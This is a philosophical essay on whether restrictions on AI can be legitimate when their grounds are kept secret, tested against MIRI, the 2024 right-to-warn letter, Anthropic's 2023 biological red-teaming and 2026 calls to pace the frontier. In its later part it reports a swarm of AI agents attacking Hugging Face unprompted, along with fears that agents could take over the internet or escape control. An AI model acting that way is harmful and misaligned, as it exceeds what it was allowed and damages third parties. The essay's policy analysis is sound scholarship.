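# Can AI restrictions be legitimate when the reasons for them are kept secret?

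## What does public reason demand, and why do withheld grounds seem to violate it?

Many political philosophers hold some version of public reason, the requirement that coercive rules be justifiable by reasons that the people subject to them can accept or assess. Secret evidence is hard to reconcile with this requirement because the public cannot assess it. Proponents of restricting artificial intelligence withhold some of their evidence and arguments because they think the content is dangerous, or because a contract or a security classification forbids them to share it.

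Suppose a legislature passes a two-year training ban, which forbids AI training runs (the long computations that produce AI models) above a set size and backs the prohibition with heavy fines. The law's sponsors cite a finding but will not describe it, because they say a description would let others reproduce the danger. Suppose also that the finding is correct and that describing it would be as dangerous as they say. A company that must shelve its plans has still never seen what justifies the law, and neither have the citizens in whose name the state enforces it. Whether that is a defect in the law or just an unfortunate fact about dangerous knowledge depends on what a state owes to the people it coerces.

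### Legitimacy and coercion

Legitimacy, in this debate, means the moral permissibility of exercising political power over people. A law can be wise, lawful and popular and still lack it. Social scientists often use the word differently, following Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when its subjects believe that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates that descriptive concept from the normative one. An institution can easily have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the examples of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which were respected until their misconduct came out. They write about software that makes decisions about people, and complain that others writing on the subject keep mistaking public acceptance, fairness, accuracy, expertise or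 efficiency for legitimacy. With the training ban, expertise is the easiest of these to mistake for legitimacy. If the sponsors are the best-informed people in the country, they are probably the people to ask about large training runs, but it doesn't follow that they may fine anyone who doesn't take their word.

Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does, which distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. Much recent work starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 analysis, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry. On this analysis, one party coerces another when it aims to keep the other from doing something, credibly announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive than not doing it, and succeeds at least partly because the other wants to avoid that consequence. The training ban meets these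 conditions as soon as one company drops a planned run for fear of the fine, but a pledge that companies may abandon without penalty does not. Most people think coercion needs a justification but is not always wrong, since no society seems able to manage without it.

### Rawls's principle and his limit on reasons

Free societies produce lasting disagreement about religion, morality and the good life, much of it between people who reason well. Public reason concerns how such people, who share political power as equals, can justify to one another what they do with it. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1997) gives the answer that later writers either build on or attack. His principle of legitimacy holds that exercising political power is proper only if those who exercise it sincerely believe their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other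 citizens might reasonably accept those reasons.

Under this principle, a law can bind even citizens who voted against it and still think it a mistake, so long as everyone concerned has argued and voted reasonably. The principle rules out terms that people would accept only because somebody dominates or manipulates them, or because they bargain from a weaker position. Rawls applies it to the constitution and to some statutes, but not all.

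Rawls also limits which considerations can serve as reasons. His earlier book *Political Liberalism* (1993), quoted in Klosko's *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, allows citizens to appeal to general beliefs that people now accept, to common-sense forms of reasoning, and to the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". Klosko takes this to mean that admissible reasons are demonstrable and replicable. This most obviously excludes appeals to scripture or religious authority, which bind only those who already share the faith.

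A scriptural argument is public but rests on premises that many people reject, whereas a withheld finding might rest on premises that everyone accepts, such as ordinary experiments and statistics. A defender of the ban could therefore say that the finding falls within Rawls's limit because it is science, and that all it lacks is publication.

That reply is weaker than it looks. Scientific conclusions become uncontroversial by surviving the attention of people who had every chance to object, and nobody outside a small circle has had that chance here. Replicability is awkward too. If any competent group could repeat the work and get the same result, the finding would make a good public reason, and this is also why the sponsors are afraid to describe it. Klosko connects the limit on reasons with an older liberal hostility to arguments from authority and to obscurantism, and that strand of the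 tradition bears on secrets more directly than the worry about religion does. (Klosko himself likes the restriction but doubts that Rawls can derive it from ideas that citizens actually share, as Rawls's own method requires. Anyone who turns it against secret grounds takes on that doubt as well.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* entry discusses several foundations for this requirement, including autonomy, civic friendship, justice and respect. Of these, respect best supports the case against secret grounds. In the philosopher Charles Larmore's well-known version of the argument, someone who gets people to conform by the threat of force alone treats them as objects to push around and ignores their capacity to think and respond to reasons. To respect them as ends, in Kant's phrase, one must be able to justify coercive principles to them as well as to oneself.

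Larmore's argument can be applied to the training ban, though he does not do so himself. The company faces a fine, and the sponsors have assured it that a good reason for the ban exists. It can think about the fine, but it can think very little about the reason, beyond guessing whether the sponsors are reliable. In a 1958 passage that Klosko cites, Rawls described fair dealing as a relation between people who have no authority over one another and who can face each other openly and defend their positions by principles that each could accept. The sponsors can't defend the ban in this way, because they have to withhold the reason for it.

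But Rawls's text has a gap that a defender of the ban can use. The principle concerns the reasons that we would offer "were we to state them as government officials", which, read literally, is hypothetical. Sponsors who reasonably believe that anyone who saw the finding would accept it seem to satisfy the principle without showing it to anyone. Song notes in *Rawls's Liberal Principle of Legitimacy* that Rawls says little to develop or explain the principle, so the wording alone probably won't settle whether the reasons must be disclosed.

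Two other parts of Rawls's view count against the literal reading. He holds that officials have a moral duty of civility to explain their reasons to other citizens. He also puts great weight on publicity, which Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, reconstructs in terms of common knowledge: everyone can reasonably accept a public reason, everyone knows this, and everyone knows that everyone knows it. Reasonable citizens also accept the principle of legitimacy. So when a constitution is legitimate, they know that public reasons support it, and therefore know that it is legitimate. Brinkmann offers this only as a likely reading, and he states it for constitutions. If it holds for statutes too, a reason examined only behind closed doors cannot be a public reason, however good it is.

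### Three causes of withholding

The sponsors justify their silence by treating the finding as an information hazard. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from spreading true information, because the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The sponsors are therefore also claiming that the finding is correct, which outsiders cannot check.

Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous without the details because a well-prepared developer can work them out. Sometimes just showing that something is possible (he mentions the nuclear bomb) makes it more likely that someone will replicate it. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of the many things already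 published is the dangerous one.

These differences determine how much the sponsors of the training ban could safely say. If the danger lies in data, they could publish their conclusion and withhold the data. If it lies in the idea, even a one-sentence summary may reveal too much. The ban itself also reveals a little, since readers can infer from a size limit written into law roughly the size at which somebody found something. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires in this way, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is worth having.

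People may withhold the grounds for a restriction because disclosure would be hazardous, because a researcher has signed a non-disclosure agreement, or because a state has classified the material. Bostrom's typology can accommodate the last two, under the risk that a competitor obtains a firm's intellectual property and the risk that an enemy grows stronger by learning something. But the typology classifies harms, and for the legitimacy of a law it matters more who could lift the secrecy, which differs considerably between the three cases.

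It is hard to see why people should obey a law whose grounds they may not examine merely because two private parties agreed to keep those grounds secret. A contract binds its parties, who can release each other from it. A legislature could also override the agreement or compensate the company for its losses from disclosure.

Classification is an official decision, so officials can reverse it, or they can show the material to legislators or judges with security clearance without declassifying it. Classification poses a special problem because the body that coerces people may also decide what they learn about the reasons for the coercion.

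A waiver or declassification order does not make a real information hazard safe to publish, because the content is equally dangerous whoever authorises its release. Instead of publishing the finding in the ordinary way, its holders can describe it in terms too general to help an attacker, let a few trusted people inspect it, or wait until defences exist.

One finding can be subject to all three restrictions. A laboratory might make the finding under contract, judge it dangerous, and report it to a government that then classifies it. Lifting one restriction would leave the others in place. A sponsor who says only that the finding "can't be shared" doesn't tell the public which remedy to ask for.

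### The objection in premises

The case against the ban can now be stated as an argument. Its first premise comes from the public reason tradition, and its step about secrecy has a close precedent in Brinkmann. Applying the argument to AI goes beyond both sources.

1. The state may coerce people only for sufficient reasons that those people can assess.
2. The decisive reason for the two-year training ban is a finding that its sponsors withhold.
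3. The people whom the ban binds cannot assess a finding whose content they do not have.
4. So the sponsors have not justified the ban to the people it binds, and the state may not enforce it.

"Decisive" in the second premise means that the finding is a load-bearing ground: without it, the remaining public case no longer supports the ban.

Brinkmann's precedent is the case of Anthony, a conscript whose country forces him to fight in a war. He looks hard for a moral justification and finds none. The war is just, but only the top politicians and diplomats know why, and they keep the reason secret. Brinkmann finds it at least morally troubling to make him fight. Anthony has nothing from which he could construct an argument for the war, unlike someone who has heard the argument and disagrees with it.

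Brinkmann's account of accessible knowledge helps clarify the word "can" in premises 1 and 3, which matters to both. A truth is accessible to someone who could realistically come to know it by following some procedure. Brinkmann does not know the capital of the Gambia, but it is accessible to him because he could look it up, whereas quantum mechanics is beyond his training and abilities. The withheld finding is inaccessible for a different reason, which is that other people are keeping it from citizens, so no amount of effort or schooling will help. That makes a restriction based on it worse than a law based on physics too hard for most citizens, because independent physicists can at least read the physics and argue about it in public.

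The objection applies even if the finding is true. Anthony's war is just by stipulation, and the problem remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on public reason explains that it sits between two more familiar tests, whether people consent to a rule and whether the principle behind it is true, and would be redundant if it reduced to either. *The Truth in Political Liberalism* accepts that there are truths about what we should do, but maintains that political coercion still needs a justification in acceptable terms. So later vindication doesn't seem to cure the problem. If the sponsors published the finding in the third year and every expert agreed with it, they would have shown that the ban was wise, but the state would still have enforced it for two years on people who could not examine the grounds.

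The objection also doesn't accuse the sponsors of lying. Rawls's principle includes a sincerity condition and a condition about what fellow citizens might accept. Sponsors who believe everything they say meet the first, so if they violate the principle, they do so by failing the second. Secrecy does make error and deceit harder to rule out, which is probably why people confuse this objection with complaints about error and dishonesty. But evidence of the sponsors' good character answers only the complaint about dishonesty, unless trusting a person can substitute for inspecting the evidence.

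Some defenders of restrictions think that it can, and they deny premise 3. People who have examined the finding could publicly attest to what it supports, and citizens could assess that attestation and the record of those who make it. Whether this counts as assessing the reason depends partly on how strict the test is. The strictest test requires everyone to accept a consideration as a reason, while the loosest requires only that everyone see that it is justified by its holder's own standards. Denying premise 2 requires no philosophical argument, only the claim that the published evidence supports the ban by itself and the secret finding merely adds urgency. That claim may be true of one restriction and false of another.

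Most philosophical replies challenge premise 1. One appeals to second-order publicity, which means open debate about whether and why something may be kept secret. On this view, although citizens can't assess the finding, they can assess the case for hiding it, and that may be enough.

Another reply starts from the principle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* entry, that a coercive law is justified when each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. The entry stresses that nobody needs to have presented that reason to them, and that it need not be common knowledge. Theorists also often imagine citizens as better informed than they are, so a citizen might "have" a reason that lies in a finding she has never heard of. The reply depends on how much information we imagine her having. If that includes the finding itself, nearly any well-founded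 secret policy will pass, and premise 1 will require little more than good reasons.

A strict follower of Rawls could instead deny that premise 1 covers the ban. Rawls requires public reasons for constitutional essentials (the structure of government, basic rights and liberties) and for matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income and wealth. Legislators may vote on other questions without them, and a temporary cap on one industrial process looks like ordinary regulation. *Coercion and the Subject Matter of Public Justification* (Boettcher 2017) also argues that decisions about the basic institutional structure, rather than coercive law as such, are what must be justified. Critics answer that almost everything a government does affects someone's liberties or the distribution of resources, at least indirectly, and the philosopher Jonathan Quong applies the requirement to laws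 generally. The narrower reading would permit the training ban, but it would also permit a great deal of other legislation passed on secret grounds, which many supporters of public reason will find hard to accept.

Brinkmann's own reply is the most direct. He introduces Anthony only to argue that a government can be legitimate or illegitimate without ordinary observers being able to know which. One of his arguments is that injustice can defeat legitimacy and people can be unable to detect injustice, so they can be unable to tell whether an institution is legitimate. He gives the example of a gifted working-class student of colour whom a prejudiced college wears down until he leaves. The tutors, the other students and the student himself all conclude that he lacked talent.

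This seems right, but it doesn't obviously bear on premise 1. The example shows that a concealed wrong can make a law illegitimate. One could consistently accept that and still deny that a concealed justification is ever enough to make a law legitimate, which is what the sponsors of the training ban need. Defending the ban this way would take a stronger claim, such as the instrumentalist view that legitimacy depends on how much moral good an exercise of power achieves, whether or not anyone can see that it does. Brinkmann points out that the demand for transparency has been a main objection to that view, and that instrumentalism becomes easier to defend without it.

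## Which calls for AI restrictions actually depend on withheld grounds?

The objection applies to the two-year training ban because the example stipulates that a secret finding is the decisive reason for it. Real campaigns for AI restrictions don't come with that stipulation, so anyone who raises the objection against one has to show that the case for it depends at least partly on the secret evidence. This step is easy to skip because a mention of confidential evidence can make the rest of the case look confidential too.

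### The load-bearing test

A restriction depends on withheld grounds if the public evidence alone would not justify a policy that strict. In the training-ban example, the public evidence might justify making companies report large runs, and perhaps a six-month delay while inspectors examine them, but not a two-year prohibition. The ban would then depend on the withheld finding, though the reporting duty and the delay would not. Sponsors who defended the ban by citing public evidence that large runs are risky would be justifying only a weaker law.

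The test sorts calls for restriction into three groups. In the first, the public case is complete, because advocates withhold nothing or what they withhold makes no difference to the argument. In the second, the public case is sufficient, but private evidence strengthens it, usually by making supporters more confident or more hurried. In the third, the case is insufficient without the withheld grounds. Premise 2 of the objection is true only of the third group.

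Reasonable people disagree about how much support a coercive policy needs, and therefore about whether the public case for it is sufficient. Someone who thinks a state may order safety tests whenever a product could plausibly kill many people needs less public evidence than someone who wants a demonstrated harm first. Both can honestly reach different conclusions about whether the same testing law depends on withheld grounds. But they disagree about the burden of proof, which they can debate in public.

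The public case also includes everything anyone has published, whether or not the advocate cites it. So a policy can change groups even if its text stays the same, for instance when an independent laboratory publishes results similar to the secret ones.

A public case for restrictions can be complete, and so pass the test, but still be a bad argument. Critics should then explain what is wrong with the argument instead of objecting to secrecy. Advocates also make many claims without defending them, often because they see no need to, which doesn't mean they are hiding an argument. A ground is nondisclosable when someone offers it but declines to reveal its content, so we should be able to find where they say they are withholding something. If they never say so, a critic who still assumes there is a secret argument is relying on evidence that nobody can inspect.

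### Secrecy without a restriction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, is an obvious place to look for calls that depend on withheld grounds, because it has announced a policy of secrecy. Its researcher Nate Soares, signing as Nate (2018), explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them.

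Soares gave several reasons for MIRI's secrecy. MIRI was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders takes time. Researchers who expected to publish were shying away from ideas that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms. MIRI also could not tell in advance which insights would help people build more powerful AI. Its results might be like interval arithmetic, a way of computing with guaranteed error bounds, which makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster. In that case, Soares said, MIRI should publish them widely. Or they might be like probability theory, which doesn't classify pictures of cats by itself, but which the people who discovered modern machine learning relied on heavily. Publishing results like that might speed up the technology that MIRI worried about. He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks, including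 fewer recruits, less outside criticism and less money.

MIRI restricted only its own publishing, so its policy is not a test case for restrictions on others, such as the draft laws that would forbid other people to publish. Soares wrote that MIRI's aim was research, not persuasion, and that he was not trying to give an argument that would move every rational person to adopt the same strategy.

What is withheld also affects whether a call for restrictions depends on it. MIRI withheld technical work on making AI systems easier to aim at chosen goals, but in the same post Soares argued publicly for the danger itself, without relying on that work. He pointed out that evolution selected human ancestors for reproducing and produced people who use birth control, so a training process that selects an AI system for one thing may likewise produce a system that pursues another.

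Secrets play a larger part in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024 by thirteen current and former employees of AI companies. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the risks are. They added that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

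One could read this as a hint that the signatories know something terrible and want AI stopped. But they asked for nothing of the kind. They wanted companies to:

- give up agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support open criticism, with protection for trade secrets;
- refrain from retaliating against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

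None of these principles limits what a company may build or train.

The signatories also never used the non-public information as a premise. They argued that companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, that companies are obliged to share little information with governments and none with civil society, and that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct while many AI risks are not yet regulated. Outsiders can check all of these claims. The argument requires that the secrets exist, but it does not depend on what they are. The public case is therefore complete without them, and the objection fails against it.

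If anything, the signatories share the worry behind the objection. William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI, attached the letter to his Senate testimony that September. He told the senators that companies must share the results of safety tests, and that the public and the scientific community must be involved in decisions about technology that puts everyone at risk (Saunders, 2024). Another writer could argue from the letter that insiders know things they can't say, and that the state should therefore ban large training runs. That argument would depend on withheld grounds, but the signatories didn't make it.

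### The biological warning of 2023

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, came much closer to relying on a secret in July 2023. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month project of red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to extract harmful biological information from the company's model, using a secure interface without the safeguards on the public version.

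The researchers found that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed and useful knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied, but not in all of them. Larger models seemed more capable, and Anthropic thought that access to tools could add to the danger. It concluded that models without safeguards could help someone misuse biology faster than they could with only the internet. The effect was probably small at the time but growing fast, and the risk might become real within two to three years.

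Anthropic called the details "highly sensitive" and gave them to government officials and other laboratories. The public did not learn in which areas the model gave dangerous answers, how often it did so, or how it scored on the quantitative evaluations the team had built.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a Senate subcommittee the same warning a day earlier. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he said he would describe the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered a fuller private briefing to any interested senator. He said that some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and that models at the time could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He said a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them in two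 to three years, unless developers added safeguards.

Half of that extrapolation was public. Amodei gave growth rates for the number of chips used to train a model (two to five times a year), the speed of the chips (doubling every one to two years) and the efficiency of the algorithms (doubling yearly). Multiplied together, these give between six-fold and twenty-fold growth in computing power a year. Predicting when models could give dangerous help with biology also requires knowing how quickly results on the secret tests improved with scale, and Anthropic disclosed only the direction of that change.

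Some of Amodei's requests depend on the withheld biological findings more than others. He wanted public funding for research on measuring AI systems, and the case for that requires no biological findings. He also wanted the United States to secure the supply chain from chip-making equipment to stored models, and his argument was largely that the technology must be kept from adversaries and thieves.

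His most coercive proposal was that new models should have to pass safety tests during development and before release. The biology was part of his case, but he also cited cyberattacks, bias, privacy, systems that might escape human control, and the difficulty of discovering what a model can do without releasing it widely. A testing law is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous, so its supporters don't have to prove the danger first. The withheld details strengthen the case for mandatory testing, but the public case looks sufficient without them, at least to anyone who accepts similar rules for aircraft.

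The timetable is different. If Congress had forbidden the release of larger models from 2025 because biological help would be complete by then, the ban would have depended on the secret test results. Amodei did not ask for such a ban. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary, but he presented the slowdown as a possible result of models failing their tests. Any such slowdown would have been based on separate evidence, the failed tests, which officials might have published or kept secret.

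A ground can also persuade people more than the logic of the case requires. According to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), the possibility of a biological attack alarmed senators of both parties at the hearing. A White House executive order also made biological threats a focus of model testing and set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). A specific threshold needs a more specific justification than a general duty to test, but the officials who chose this one did not necessarily get their justification from Anthropic's private briefings.

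Sceptics can complain that nobody outside the briefings can check the biological claims, and they are largely right about the 2023 publications. An outside biologist could not judge whether the "expert-level" answers were hard to find elsewhere, because she didn't know what the questions were. Other developers writing publicly had little more to go on. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* cites papers for the claim that models can share information related to biological threats, but refers to Anthropic's similar findings as "statements".

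However, some of the evidence a sceptic would want was missing for reasons other than secrecy. Anthropic's list of experiments it still wanted to run included measuring how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine. That is arguably the most important number in the dispute, and disclosing every detail of the 2023 project might not have supplied it.

One reply to the complaint is that publishing the details would itself be dangerous. A list of the steps in weapons production where a model gives good help would show an attacker where to start, which is close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. That justifies hiding the list, but it justifies much less secrecy about methods. OpenAI's study shows how little a laboratory may need to hide. It reproduces a dangerous exchange with part of the text blacked out, and it explains its principle that researchers should measure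 risk as improvement over existing resources. Readers can criticise a method like that without seeing the model's answers.

Others point out that Anthropic was not alone. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told a Senate forum that his biosecurity firm had been working with model developers since February of that year on red teaming, evaluations and controlled experiments. This shows that outside specialists took part, though they worked with the companies whose models they examined. In a later post, Anthropic concedes that scepticism about its focus on biology is understandable, since language models are generalists, but notes that every safety framework from a frontier laboratory mentions biological risk. This agreement is weaker evidence because it is unclear how far the laboratories reached it independently.

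### Calls for a halt or a slower pace

MIRI eventually turned to persuasion. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky call for an international halt to developing superhuman AI. Given MIRI's history, a reader may wonder whether such an extreme demand is based on unpublished results.

Soares's argument is public, so anyone can dispute it. In comments reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Soares describes experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and those who put it above 90 per cent. He says that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, it would be closed at once. He also thinks that security measures would be useless once AI systems seriously began to improve themselves. The bridge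 comparison is open to challenge because it assumes that closing AI development is about as feasible as closing a bridge, and that waiting does little harm.

MIRI's public case for a halt doesn't rely on hidden results, so the objection from secrecy doesn't apply to it. The unpublished research from 2018 may have made some people at MIRI more pessimistic, but an advocate's public reasons can differ from what convinced him. A halt is a far stronger policy than mandatory testing, so it needs far more support. If the published argument doesn't provide that support, MIRI's case is bad for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

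A closed meeting shows only that the public was excluded, though it can raise a similar suspicion. Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent AI researcher who had endorsed the 2024 letter on the right to warn, gave Congress a closed briefing in September 2026. Amodei, by contrast, identified something he was withholding when he told the Senate in 2023 that a private briefing would contain more detail than his testimony. Unless Hinton or a legislator cites undisclosed content from the 2026 briefing as a reason for some restriction, there is nothing to apply the test to. Government actions are more likely to depend on secret reasons. For example, the US restricted AI models in 2026 on unpublished grounds.

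Far more insiders signed the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" than the 2024 letter. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the employees who signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

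The signatories gave their reasons in a few sentences. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They added that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow them all down together.

Only the first of these might depend on private knowledge, because the companies' belief presumably comes partly from what they see in their own laboratories. But the signatories said only that automation "could" be close, and building an option to slow down makes sense even if the odds are fairly modest. Anthropic, in endorsing the statement, cited research on the subject that it had published a month before. The case for this request can therefore be made entirely from public information. Opponents also need no confidential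 information to argue that the tools would invite abuse or that rivals would cheat.

Mowshowitz approves of the statement's wording partly because people could sign without agreeing on how large the risks are or whether it was time to act. That also makes it less likely that the signatories share an undisclosed argument. Some went well beyond the statement in their own comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, for example, thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban might soon be urgently desirable. A ban would need much more evidence than the statement contains, and it would be a mistake to count every signature as support for one.

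*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a preserved copy of the list, in which 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous. The anonymity is a problem for readers who want to defer to the signatories' expertise, since they can't tell whom they would be trusting, but it doesn't affect the stated reasons.

Amodei went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models' capabilities. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network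 of hijacked computers.

The second reason is easy to assess because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation of the incident. The first is harder to assess because the underlying records belong to the companies. Amodei refers readers to accounts published by OpenAI and Anthropic, but a risk report he links to is redacted. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's lengthy safety documents that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

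That admission raises a problem that the load-bearing test can't detect, because the test only removes hidden evidence for a policy. A company that controls its own disclosures could also leave out evidence against one. Still, Amodei doesn't ask readers to accept a slowdown based on the omitted pages, and he doesn't attribute his forecast of six to twelve months to confidential data. He calls the forecast a worry, and readers may find it thinly supported.

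His proposals differ in how much they depend on withheld evidence. He wants companies to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they can verify what the companies claim about safety. The public case for this is complete, because the main reason for it is that outsiders can't see inside the laboratories, and they already know that. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The incident and the published accounts give this some support, though a reader who doubts the companies' figures may find it insufficient. Private evidence probably strengthens the case for limits, and how much the case depends on it will vary with how strict the limits are.

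Amodei published his proposed speed limit on AI self-improvement along with his reasons, so critics have been able to raise serious objections. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, compares the proposal with the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. It argues that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside just like one where an AI is answering questions. It also raises the suspicion that the industry wants rules that serve its own interests.

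In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed putting these ideas into law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves, and would pace frontier development more generally. Amodei still rejects a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If so, the argument is missing, but no one has claimed to be keeping it secret.

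A legal speed limit would have to specify a speed, however, and the choice of speed could depend on withheld grounds. Suppose legislators based the limit on internal measurements that the laboratories refuse to publish. The general case for having a limit would be public, but a company fined for exceeding this one could not find out why it wasn't set twice as high.

Embedded evaluators might publish the missing evidence, if their contracts let them. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their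 conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text, routinely redacts confidential information, and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that valuable trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. If a legislature later bases a speed limit on one of these reports, whether the public evidence is enough to justify the limit may depend on what the company removed.

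## Does a withheld argument fail every version of the test?

The sponsors of the two-year training ban could admit that it depends on a withheld finding but deny that this makes it illegitimate. Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason public, and the finding might meet a loose standard even if it fails a strict one.

The options are usually set out using the philosopher Kevin Vallier's distinction between a reason and the standards people use to evaluate it. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. Evaluative standards are the norms by which other people judge whether someone is justified in holding that reason. *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* (Badano and Bonotti, 2019) includes among these standards moral principles, rules for collecting evidence and drawing inferences, and general beliefs about how the world works. For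 the training ban, the reason is whatever the sponsors found, and the standards include the ordinary rules for running an experiment and analysing its results.

Suppose a legislator offers a reason for a coercive law. Vallier distinguishes three tests of whether it may count, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public justification states roughly as follows:

- Under shareability, it counts only if members of the public regard it as justified for every one of them by common standards.
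- Under accessibility, it counts if they all regard it as justified for the legislator by common standards, even if some of them don't accept it themselves.
- Under intelligibility, it counts if they all regard it as justified for the legislator by the legislator's own standards, which nobody else needs to hold.

Being justified in this sense is fairly easy, because Vallier requires only that the legislator make no gross error. Badano and Bonotti suggest that a gross error might be overlooking a counterexample to one's own generalisation, mistaking a sufficient condition for a necessary one, or giving hardly any weight to an important value. A citizen can therefore think that an argument is outweighed and still grant that it is accessible. The common standards also have to be fairly abstract. If citizens had to agree on exact trade-offs between values, and had the same facts, they would have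 nothing left to disagree about, and accessibility would become shareability.

### The case for each standard

Jonathan Quong defends shared reasons by appealing to sincerity. Tyndal (2019) sets out his argument in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement* in order to reject it. On Quong's principle, a person may endorse a law only if she reasonably believes that she and her fellow citizens are justified in endorsing it. In political argument, she may offer them only considerations that she reasonably believes they would be justified in accepting. Quong thinks nobody can reasonably believe this about arguments that rest on one person's religion or philosophy, so he allows only shared reasons. He values this kind of sincerity because it separates public reasoning from manipulation and helps citizens respect one another as free and equal.

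People can share reasons and still disagree. In the 3:16 interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong explains that reasonable people by definition share an ideal of society as fair cooperation between free and equal citizens. Their disputes about justice take place within that framework, but their disputes about the good life may not.

Tyndal replies that proposing a law is not the same as demanding that others obey it. He says that someone who argues from her religion is only telling people what moves her, and that a citizen with no sufficient reason to accept the proposal can still defeat it. He grants that manipulation is wrong but notes that people can manipulate with shared reasons too. This reply supports religious citizens much more than the sponsors of the ban. Tyndal limits his claim to citizens who are not officials, and his speaker makes her argument in public,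 where others may learn from it or show its flaws. The legislators who sponsor the ban withhold their argument and enforce its conclusion.

Badano and Bonotti think that shareability excludes too much. Well-informed and well-meaning people, including scientists, disagree about complex evidence. Climate scientists agree that human emissions are warming the planet but disagree sharply about the time frame and about what mitigation or adaptation could achieve in each region, which legislators often need to know. A rule that admitted only agreed conclusions would keep most of this science out of politics. Badano and Bonotti therefore reject Rawls's restriction to uncontroversial science. They think it is enough for scientists to share abstract standards for a good theory, and borrow a list from the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

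They also think that intelligibility admits too many reasons. They argue that if other people can see only that a reason is justified by its holder's own standards, the public has confirmed only that the reason is private.

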